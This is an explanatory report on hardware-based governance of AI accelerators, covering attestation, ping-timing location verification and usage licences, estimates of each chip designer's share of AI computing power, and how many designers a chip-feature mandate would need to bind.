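# Nvidia's dominance, custom AI chips and how many designers a chip-feature mandate must bind

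## What is a chip-feature mandate, and why does the number of chip designers matter?

A chip-feature mandate is a legal requirement that AI accelerators carry, or be covered by, a particular security or verification function. AI accelerators are data-centre chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A mandate might require any such chip to prove which country it is in, or to stop working when a permit runs out. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units). Google, Amazon, Meta and others also have custom chips, which are accelerators that one company commissions for its own workloads. Google's TPU is the best known.

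Interest in these rules grew largely out of export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the restrictions, has trouble tracking chips once a buyer has them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recount a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men's scheme sent restricted machines to China and then put out dummy servers with the right serial-number stickers for inspectors to count. Putting the check in the hardware is attractive mostly because a secret key inside a working chip is much harder to move than a sticker. Avellar and Grunewald add that the same checks could later help states monitor each other's compliance with an international agreement on AI.

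But a mandate has to fall on somebody who can do the work, and an accelerator passes through many hands.

### From architecture to data centre

An accelerator starts as an architecture, which specifies how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how they reach memory, and how one chip exchanges data with the next. The company that specifies the architecture is the designer. It also decides whether the chip will contain a small security processor with protected storage for keys, and it normally controls the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that most research on chip features uses as its example, checks a digital signature on its firmware at start-up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides what firmware the chip will accept, even long after it is sold.

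In the next stage, physical design, engineers turn the architecture into an exact layout of billions of transistors, fitted to one factory's process. Nvidia does most of this itself. Many companies with custom chips hire a design partner, such as Broadcom or Marvell, which may also manage production. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) expects that adding a security circuit at this stage would be routine, because much of a modern layout consists of ready-made blocks from outside suppliers. Adding one after the layout is final requires a new version of the chip.

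Then a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies, produces it. For the most advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which uses lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC can effectively block a design by refusing to manufacture it, but it prints the layout its customers send and has no say in their firmware. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory, and testing follows. During these steps, the production line burns a unique secret into each chip if the designer has provided for one.

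Companies such as Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE and Super Micro install the finished accelerators in servers, alongside an ordinary processor called the host CPU. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from the server builders, as Avellar and Grunewald describe, while others buy from resellers, which a few large distributors supply. Most resellers are small, and they operate all over the world. Under present US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for a later resale unless they know that the reseller means to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is responsible, but proving a violation can require company records or an inspection in another country.

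At the end of the path, an operator installs the machines. The operator may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft) or a neocloud (a smaller firm whose main business is renting out accelerators). It controls the building, the power and the network. Control of the network matters because a chip cannot respond to a distant server if the operator's firewall blocks the message.

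A merchant chip is one that its designer sells to outside customers, who take possession of it. A captive chip stays in the data centres of the company that designed it, even if outsiders rent time on it. Because the same company designs, owns and operates a captive chip, there is no chain of resellers to track. The same chip can be either type, depending on whether it is sold. A TPU in Google's own building is captive, but an identical TPU that another company buys for its own building is a merchant chip.

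### What a mandate could require

Proposals mostly ask for attestation, location verification or usage licences, and the other two lean heavily on attestation.

An attestation is a signed statement of identity or condition. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's hardware, sets out how a GPU produces one. The GPU mixes its built-in secret with measurements of its own firmware and derives a pair of keys from the result. With the private key it signs a report, and a chain of certificates ties that key back to the individual device. Whoever is checking, the verifier, first confirms the signatures and makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates, then compares the firmware measurements with a list of known-good values. Altered firmware should give values that are not on the list. Nvidia built this so that cloud customers could be sure their data was going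 to a genuine GPU; a regulator would borrow it to be sure which chip it was hearing from. (A company can also give an attestation, say a signed declaration of its stock of chips. That rests on the company's honesty and its auditors, with no cryptography inside the chip to back it up.)

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and attackers can forge them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study that set out the case for timing a chip's replies, cites a demonstration of such forgery that cost about $200.

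A usage licence limits how much a chip can run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe three parts: a meter, a licence and a throttle. The meter tracks use by counting, for example, clock cycles or bytes moved to memory. The licence is a signed digital file that permits a certain amount of use, and the throttle slows or stops the chip once that amount is used up. Each licence names one device, so an owner cannot use the same file on other chips, and carries a number that must rise with every renewal, so an old file cannot be reused. Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons, in which customers pay to unlock processor functions.

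Petrie argues for renewals over an "off" command from a regulator because nobody can count on the command arriving. The chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and off the internet, so it has to be off by default. This default is also the feature that alarms chip buyers most. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on location verification, disclaims any requirement for a kill switch, and CAIS Action Fund's campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, stresses this.

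How many of these features existing chips can gain depends on what their designers built into them years ago. A software update cannot burn a secret into finished silicon, and an owner can probably copy an identity stored only in software. If a chip already holds a secret, updates can add many of the features. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, a service in which a small program on the host machine reports on a customer's GPUs and draws on Nvidia's attestation software. IAPS judges that the security modules in Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators could probably support location verification after a firmware update. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of timing servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also report a rudimentary prototype on the H100, and that Nvidia's own version will reportedly arrive first on its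 newer Blackwell chips.

All of those estimates are for designers whose chips have the right parts, so they do not apply to a custom chip that lacks a per-device key.

Firmware has its own weakness, because an owner may try to reinstall an older version that lacks the new function. The H100 appears to have protection against this, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) it is probably not secure enough, so a serious agreement could need new chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes sending early usage licences as firmware updates to exported chips, but estimates that hardening the hardware against owners who attack it would take 18 months to four years.

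Petrie's hardened version, which requires new silicon, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which prevents some essential operation until it receives a valid licence. Defeating a single firmware lock unlocks the whole chip, but here an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks would take up little of the chip's area. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. However, the design exists only on paper, and Ansari classes hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

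### How a ping limits the distance

The favoured way of verifying location is to time a signed reply, or "ping". It goes like this:

1. A landmark server, a machine at a known place, sends the chip a random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key. The host CPU carries the messages back and forth but cannot produce the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
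4. The server halves the round-trip time and converts it into a distance.

The challenge has to be random, or the owner could record one good answer and replay it from anywhere. The server also repeats the measurement and keeps the fastest result, since congestion can slow a message down but never speeds one up. (An unsigned technical note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about twenty tries.)

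Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. If a ping takes *T* milliseconds to reach a chip, the chip is at most 200 × *T* km away. A 10 ms round trip means 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It may be much closer, because a slow router can also delay the ping.

IAPS worked through two examples using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo would reply with a one-way time of 4.665 ms, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka, a radius that does not reach China. A chip smuggled to Shanghai would show 24.24 ms, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km, an area that includes much of China as well as Japan. The second reading can't confirm that the chip is in Japan, which is enough to start an investigation, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in Shanghai.

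If the smuggler leaves a relay in Tokyo to answer for the chip in Shanghai, the relay cannot sign the challenge, because the key is in Shanghai. It has to forward the challenge there and wait for the signature while the clock in Osaka runs. A relay, a VPN or a deliberate pause can only add delay, which makes the circle bigger and the chip look farther away. To make the chip look nearer, its reply would have to travel faster than light. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators deal with slow replies by treating a chip as if it might be in a forbidden country whenever the timing cannot rule that out.

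Fast private lines complicate this somewhat. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. A smuggler can avoid such detours by renting "dark fibre", which is spare private cable. Shanghai is about 1,370 km from Osaka, so a perfectly direct cable would cut the one-way time from 24 ms to just under 7 ms and shrink the circle to about 1,370 km, but not to 933 km. The limit therefore holds as long as the regulator converts time to distance at the full speed of light in fibre. Some schemes use tighter conversions, calibrated on normal, congested traffic, and under those a rented cable can make a chip look nearer than it is.

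Laser and radio links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than fibre. Allowing for that speed expands the Tokyo chip's circle to about 1,400 km, which just reaches Shanghai. IAPS trials using the stricter figure found that chips in their declared locations might fail the test more than half the time. The method also struggles over short distances. Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland are about 100 km apart, or half a millisecond by fibre, so a little added delay hides the difference. The method can usually tell Japan from China, but it should not be the only check near a border, and it gives no reading while a chip is unpowered.

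All of this assumes that the key stays in the chip. If an attacker extracts it and loads it into a decoy near the landmark, the decoy can answer promptly while the real chip is moved anywhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they win varies from one GPU to another. Across 24 Nvidia H200s, it identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

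One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a timing variation of just 1%, or 29 ms, corresponds to 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel therefore list consistent timing as a requirement, and say the method needs more research before anyone relies on it.

### Few suppliers, by which count?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for regulating AI through chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to withhold, whereas AI chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply and an inspector can count. Large clusters of them also draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues argue that a concentrated supply chain strengthens all of these properties. TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, ASML was the only maker of the lithography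 machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government that wants to require something of every advanced chip can therefore deal with a handful of firms instead of the thousands who use the chips.

A month earlier, CNAS made a similar argument about the number of countries. A few allied states host the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only they would have to agree.

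Sastry and colleagues warned that the concentration could change over time. Ansari now argues that time is running out to use the concentration in manufacturing, because the hardest features take up to four years to develop and perhaps four more to reach enough chips. The change has already begun at the design stage. O'Gara and colleagues see the chip projects of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as part of a trend towards fragmentation, and advise against tailoring features too closely to today's most common chips.

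The number of companies a mandate must bind depends on which stage of the supply chain one counts. One foundry, TSMC, dominates, and a law could forbid it to make accelerators without the feature. That would help with enforcement, but TSMC cannot supply the feature. Each designer has to put the circuit into its own layout, and the firmware has to carry the right signature and work on that designer's chips, as Nvidia's firmware will not run on a TPU.

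Counting designers comes closer to measuring the real burden, but the count depends on which chips are included. Nvidia's share of over 90% was of data-centre GPUs, so it excluded custom chips such as TPUs. A count of chips sold also leaves out captive chips, because nobody sells them. Counting by computing power includes them, and it fits the purpose of a mandate better, since governments worry about how much AI the hardware can train or run. The useful number is then the coverage count, the smallest number of designers that together supply a given share of AI computing power. That share has to be chosen first, because a mandate that covers 60% may need to bind far fewer designers than one that covers 95%. Each further designer brings another architecture, body of firmware and set of keys.

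## How many companies design AI accelerators, and how much computing power does each supply?

The longest list of designers, in market analyst Jon Peddie's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies that offer AI processors and gives one of them 95% of the hardware market. A mandate can leave out most of the 108, because the list includes designers of chips for cars, household devices and sensors. Peddie expects only about 25 of the companies to survive to 2030, most likely those in the small-device markets, where margins are too thin to interest large companies. Perhaps a dozen designers matter in data centres, and six ship enough to be visible in a worldwide total.

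### Who designs accelerators now

Nvidia sells its Blackwell generation in volume, mostly as racks that hold 72 GPUs. It has begun shipping the next generation, Rubin, but its accounts up to July 2026 included no Rubin sales, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power.

AMD's Instinct GPUs are the main merchant alternative to Nvidia's. The MI350 series went on sale in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it soon brought in most of AMD's accelerator revenue. Intel's Gaudi chips have been much less successful. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million, then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. It probably fell short again, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025.

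Google's TPU is far ahead of other custom chips. The seventh generation, Ironwood, ships in large numbers. In September 2026 Broadcom, Google's design partner, said it had begun production shipments of a version called 8i (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Google used to bring out a TPU every two years, but it has now produced two in one year and expects to go faster still (Peddie 2026, *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*).

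Amazon's Trainium2 is the only other custom chip with well over a million units in service. Its successor, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. In February 2026, Amazon said customers were running production work on it but gave no number.

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of them are the older MTIA 100 and 200, which have a small fraction of an H100's computing power. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says he expects to deploy three gigawatts of MTIA chips by the end of 2028, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027. Accelerator orders on this scale are now measured in gigawatts, the electrical power needed to run the machines. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has said little about how many.

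OpenAI is the newest company on the list. In June 2026 Tan said OpenAI's chip was on track for production late in the year, and by September Broadcom had started shipping it. The contract calls for 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. On the June call Tan also mentioned two more custom-chip customers, whose shipments would begin in late 2026, so the list will probably grow again soon.

The start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova have released little about their shipments, though Cerebras has signed a major deal with OpenAI. Groq, another start-up, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, and Nvidia then effectively took it over without formally acquiring it.

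Huawei leads in China with its Ascend line, shipping roughly 600,000 of the current 910C and 200,000 of the older 910B in 2025. Cambricon, a much smaller Beijing company, sold about 110,000 of its Siyuan 590 accelerators that year and has a reported target of 500,000 chips for 2026. Its newer Siyuan 690 was due to reach mass production in the second half of 2026.

### How Epoch AI estimates what each designer ships

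No designer regularly publishes a full count of the accelerators it ships, so the numbers have to be inferred. The main public estimate, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers the six designers that ship in volume: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Its method varies with what each company discloses.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips it sells. It starts with data-centre computing revenue, which Nvidia reports separately from networking equipment, and subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services. It then uses executives' remarks on earnings calls to split the rest among chip generations, and divides each generation's revenue by an average price to get the number of chips. In 2025 that price was about $25,000 for an H100 and between $38,000 and $49,000 for the latest Blackwell.

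Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia had begun counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% lower than Huang's, which isn't bad for an estimate built from press reports of prices.

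The estimate for AMD uses the same method but rests on weaker evidence, because AMD reports Instinct revenue together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. The strongest evidence is AMD's statement that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up 35–50% of the combined segment's $4.34 billion in revenue.

Google mostly buys TPUs for itself, so there are no sales figures to start from. The estimate goes through Broadcom instead:

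1. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips in its 2025 financial year was about $20 billion. Custom accelerators were about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and the rest was networking.
2. Google accounted for roughly 90% of the custom accelerators, or $12 billion.
3. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make: the processor itself, its memory, the packaging that joins them, and the board and power parts. For the seventh generation this comes to between $4,600 and $5,500.
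4. Broadcom then takes its margin, probably around 60% of the selling price, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. That puts a seventh-generation TPU at about $12,000.
5. The money divided by the price, with an allowance for the mix of TPU versions in each quarter, gives the number of chips.

This sort of inference can be far off, as it was for Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based the estimate on satellite images of two giant data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, and on guesses about what share of the total they held. In February Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times that number. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's figure, but it still has the least confidence in its Amazon numbers.

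Analysts disagree about Huawei's totals, so any figure involves judgement. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI favors the estimate from SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed. Cambricon publishes its unit sales in its annual report.

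Chips of different strengths can be compared in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic as a multiple of the H100's. A seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 equals about two-thirds of an H100, and a Siyuan 590 about a quarter.

### What the estimates give

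According to Epoch AI, the tracked designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 65% and Google 18%. Allowing three months for delivery and installation, Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million were in operation by then.

The most recent quarter for which Epoch AI's quarterly table has complete figures for the main designers is the third of 2025. The table predates the cut to Trainium, and its Amazon entries are accordingly too high. With the lower Trainium count put in, and Amazon's shipments for the second half of the year spread evenly, the shares come out like this:

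| Designer | Sold 2022 to September 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of that stock | Share of computing power sold, Q3 2025 | Share of spending on chips, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 | 67% | 64% | 79% |
| Google | 2.8 | 18% | 21% | 7% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Amazon | 0.9 | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Huawei | 0.6 | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Cambricon would add about 0.2% to the stock.

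A mandate that works through firmware updates depends on designers' shares of the chips already in use, whereas one that requires new circuits depends on their shares of new sales. The two sets of shares are close for now. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also puts the growth of total computing capacity over that year at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the chips in place at the start make up only about 38% of the total a year later and 15% the year after that, so if a government lets one year's chips go without the feature, their share of the total shrinks quickly.

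### How far to trust the shares

Nvidia's decline looks steeper in these data than it was. Its share of new computing power is 100% for the first nine months of 2022 because Epoch AI's table lists no other company for that period. TPUs enter at the end of 2022, though Epoch AI elsewhere treats them as tracked only from 2023. AMD, Amazon and Huawei all appear on 1 January 2024. Nvidia's share falls from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the next, even though its own sales rose by 27%. About a quarter of the new total comes from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, for which the table shows nothing before 2024.

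A fairer comparison uses only Nvidia and Google, the two designers with longer records. Nvidia supplied 85% of the computing power the two sold in 2023, 82% in 2024 and 76% in the first nine months of 2025, so Google's share rose nine points in about two years. Among all five designers, which the data cover together from 2024, Nvidia's share of new sales was almost unchanged, at 64% in 2024 and 65% in the first nine months of 2025. Most of Google's gain in that period came from the shares of AMD and Amazon.

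Nvidia and Google together supplied 78–81% of new computing power in 2024 (the range depends on how many older chips Amazon deployed) and 85% in the first nine months of 2025. A mandate binding only these two designers would therefore have covered a larger share of new computing power in that period than in 2024, even though custom chips grew.

The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for each estimate is typically about twice the bottom. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the coverage count, because the largest errors concern how Nvidia and Google divide their joint share. For the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia has 56% and Google 29% if Nvidia is at the bottom of its range and Google at the top, and 71% and 15% in the reverse case. Their joint share is about 85% in both cases.

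Shares of spending overstate how much computing power Nvidia supplies. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia received about 79% of spending on these five designers' chips but supplied 64% of the computing power. A Blackwell B200 costs Nvidia around $6,400 to make, not much more than a seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom, and the two chips have similar peak speeds. But the B200 sells for $30,000 or more, and Google gets its TPU for about $12,000. Per H100-equivalent, that is about $15,000 for the B200 at Epoch AI's average price and $5,000 for the TPU. Nvidia's price includes its own profit, while the price Google pays for its own TPUs includes only Broadcom's, and Google's gain from using them isn't recorded as chip revenue. Peddie's 95% isn't directly comparable, because it is a share of a hardware market that includes far more than data centres, but any count of sales will also overstate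 Nvidia's share of computing power. Huawei ranked second by spending that quarter, just ahead of Google, a ranking that gives a poor picture of who supplies the world's AI computing.

The H100-equivalent is a biased measure because it counts peak arithmetic and ignores memory, networking and software, which often determine how fast a model runs. Li found that capacity for agentic inference (running finished models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently better at this work than their arithmetic suggests. A count weighted towards inference would favour the designers that had sold the most chips of their newest generation, so a difference of two or three points between AMD and Amazon is not conclusive.

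Epoch AI doesn't track Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi or the start-ups' chips, and believes that together they make up less than 10% of the world's stock. The true share is probably well below that. If Meta had 900,000 chips, the top of the "hundreds of thousands" range, and each had a fifth of an H100's computing power, they would equal 180,000 H100s, under 1% of the 2025 stock. If Intel had met its 2025 target, it would have added a little over 1%. It is harder to set an upper limit for Microsoft and the start-ups.

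### The coverage count

Nvidia and Google together accounted for 83% of the stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a mandate meant to cover 80% would have to bind two designers. The table shows the number of designers needed for each of three targets, with their combined share in brackets.

| Basis | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, September 2025 | 2 (84%) | 3 (91%) | 4 (96%) |
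| New sales, Q3 2025 | 2 (85%) | 3 (91%) | 4 (96%) |
| Stock, if untracked designers hold 10% of the total | 3 (82%) | 5 (90%) | more than 5 |

The four designers in the first two rows are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, all American. Even the 95% target can be met without Huawei. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, so Huawei's 4% of the world's stock would be a large part of China's.

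Several of these counts hold only narrowly. Three designers pass 90% by one percentage point, and AMD and Amazon are close enough that either could be the third. Nvidia and Google have 83% of the year-end stock, so the third designer needs seven points to reach 90%, which is about the most AMD or Amazon could plausibly have. The count for 80% is safer, but if the missing designers held more than about 4% of the year-end total, Nvidia and Google would fall below 80% of that total and the count would rise to three.

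A 95% target raises a different problem. If untracked designers hold around 10% of computing power, binding every company that Epoch AI tracks would still fall short, and the regulator would also have to bind designers whose volumes nobody knows. It would then be hard to tell when the mandate had reached its target.

### The figures for 2026

Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling, because a larger share were more powerful types.

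Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate from the 3.7 million H100-equivalents sold in the third quarter of 2025, they would reach about 6.3 million for February to April 2026 and 8 million for May to July. TPUs would then make up about 16% of new computing power in the first period and 25% in the second. Their share over the six months would be 21%, the same as in the third quarter of 2025.

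This calculation is rough because the total comes from a trend line. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed, perhaps because buyers are between Blackwell and Rubin, and if so, Google's share was higher. The calculation is still a reason not to read too much into one good quarter. TPU output jumps when Broadcom switches production from one version to the next, and Nvidia's will probably jump when Rubin ships in large numbers.

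Broadcom's revenue suggests that custom chips are gaining share. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the same quarter, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier, with $21.7 billion expected in the next. That growth is faster than the 2.5-fold rise in computing power sold worldwide, though Broadcom's figure includes networking chips as well as accelerators. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports Tan's statement that shipments of Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's chips are all increasing. Tan has an interest in promoting custom chips, but a forecast to shareholders of the next quarter's revenue is harder to inflate than a comparison with Nvidia.

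### If custom chips keep growing

Further growth in custom chips doesn't necessarily raise the number of companies a mandate must bind to cover 80%. If Google takes sales from Nvidia, their joint share stays the same, and binding those two is still enough. Google could plausibly do this, since TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) finds its reported plans in the same range as the brokerage Fubon's estimates for Nvidia. If each had 40% of new sales, the two would still cover 80%. The count rises only if the designers outside the top two pass 20%, and they had 15% in the third quarter of 2025.

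The newcomers will find it hard to add much computing power quickly. OpenAI's contract for 2027 is for 1.3 gigawatts of chips. A seventh-generation TPU draws up to 960 watts, and a data centre draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it, so a gigawatt runs about 520,000 such chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's chip is about as efficient as that TPU, 1.3 gigawatts would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 0.4 million a quarter. On present trends, quarterly sales across the whole market will reach about 20 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2027, so OpenAI's share would be about 2%. A much more efficient chip might double that share. Meta's first gigawatt is of the same order.

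Suppose custom chips do well between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2027. Nvidia's sales of computing power double each year, while Google's and Amazon's triple, as Google's roughly did in the year to mid-2026. AMD's and Huawei's sales grow 2.5-fold a year, in line with the market, and three newcomers of OpenAI's size enter. Total sales would then reach about 22 million H100-equivalents a quarter, close to the current trend. Nvidia would have 43% and Google 33%, for a combined 76%, so reaching 80% would also require Amazon. Adding AMD would bring the total to 91%, and adding Huawei would bring it to a little under 95%, so reaching 95% would also require one of the newcomers. The number of companies needed to reach 80%, 90% and 95% would rise from two, three and four to three, four and six.

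Under fairly generous assumptions about custom chips, a mandate covering 80% or 90% of computing power must bind one more designer than in 2025. The number rises most for the 95% target, because it must include companies with 2% each, and in this scenario it requires either Huawei or all three newcomers.

The scenario could easily underestimate Nvidia's share. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference. This weakens the case for fragmentation, since custom chips were supposed to have a better chance in inference, where a company that runs the same few models all day can fit a chip to them. Nvidia has also removed one rival by absorbing Groq, whose chips were built for fast inference. Intel, a large and experienced chip company, has spent years on accelerators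 and sold very few. If Nvidia took 75% of new sales and Google kept 15%, two designers would cover 90%.

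## Who counts as the designer when Broadcom or Marvell does part of the work?

Market-share estimates count every TPU as Google's, but Broadcom lays out the chip's transistors, orders it from the factory and sells Google the finished product. A law that requires "the designer" to add a security feature could therefore apply to either company.

### How Google and Broadcom divide the work on the TPU

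According to Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture. Broadcom does the physical design, manages the supply chain and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, and Google buys the chips from Broadcom.

On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Tan said the company brings to the partnership circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, links between chips, the integration of fast memory, and packaging. Broadcom owns these designs, so a TPU probably combines Google's processing units with a good deal of Broadcom's circuitry.

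The arrangement was simple while Google had one partner and was the only buyer, but both have changed. Morningstar analysts wrote in *Broadcom*, an investment note from August 2026, that they had expected Google to bring in a second source for TPUs. Tan confirmed on the September call that there is one. Broadcom works on version 8i of the TPU, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, works on version 8t.

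Marvell, a third partner, agreed on 29 July 2026 to develop custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem", according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. The chips include inference accelerators, storage and network controllers, and near-memory compute (circuits that do some arithmetic beside the memory, so less data has to travel). A regulator would have to decide which of these count as accelerators.

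The other change is that Broadcom now delivers TPUs to a company other than Google. Tan said it had shipped the seventh-generation chip, Ironwood, "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google". CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* identifies Anthropic as the previously unnamed customer that placed a $10 billion order and then another worth $11 billion. Anthropic buys Google's design from Broadcom, Google's design partner, and doesn't own the TPU's architecture. Tan expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027.

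### Who does what on the other custom chips

| Chip | Owner of the architecture | Design partner | Who receives the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Google | Broadcom | Google and Anthropic |
| TPU 8i | Google | Broadcom | Google, and Anthropic from 2027 |
| TPU 8t | Google | MediaTek | Google, presumably |
| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell and Alchip | Amazon |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | Meta |
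| Jalapeño | OpenAI, developed with Broadcom | Broadcom | OpenAI |
| Maia | Microsoft | Not clear | Microsoft |

Amazon does more of the design work itself than Google does. Engineers at Annapurna Labs, a chip-design company Amazon bought, develop Trainium with help from Marvell and the Taiwanese design firm Alchip. Epoch AI reports that these partners earn much less from the work than Broadcom earns from the TPU, and SemiAnalysis puts Amazon's cost for a Trainium2 at only about $4,000. The partners could be earning less because they do less or because Amazon bargains harder, and the public figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

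Meta has worked with Broadcom for several years and reported spending about $987 million with it in 2024. Broadcom plans to deliver three more generations of MTIA by the end of 2027.

The line between owner and partner is hardest to draw for OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, speaks of "co-developing" chips with customers, and OpenAI has worked on custom chips for two or three years, compared with Google's ten. A newcomer probably leaves more decisions to its partner, perhaps including how the chip stores its keys. But OpenAI still decides what the chip is for, and nothing suggests that Broadcom could sell it to anyone else, so OpenAI is the better candidate for owner.

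The identity of Microsoft's partner for Maia is the main unknown. Broadcom has six custom-chip customers and, according to MarketBeat, did not name two of them on its June call. Microsoft could be one of those two.

### How large the partners' business is

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter that ended around the start of August. AI chips brought in $16.7 billion of that, and custom accelerators made up 73% of the AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion. That is nearly as much as the $13 billion they brought in during all of Broadcom's 2025 financial year.

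Tan expects AI revenue, including networking chips, of about $115 billion in the 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. An analyst added up the customers' plans and got about 30 gigawatts of chips over the two years. Tan accepted the sum but said that some of the data centres would not be ready in time, and that the revenue forecast allowed for this.

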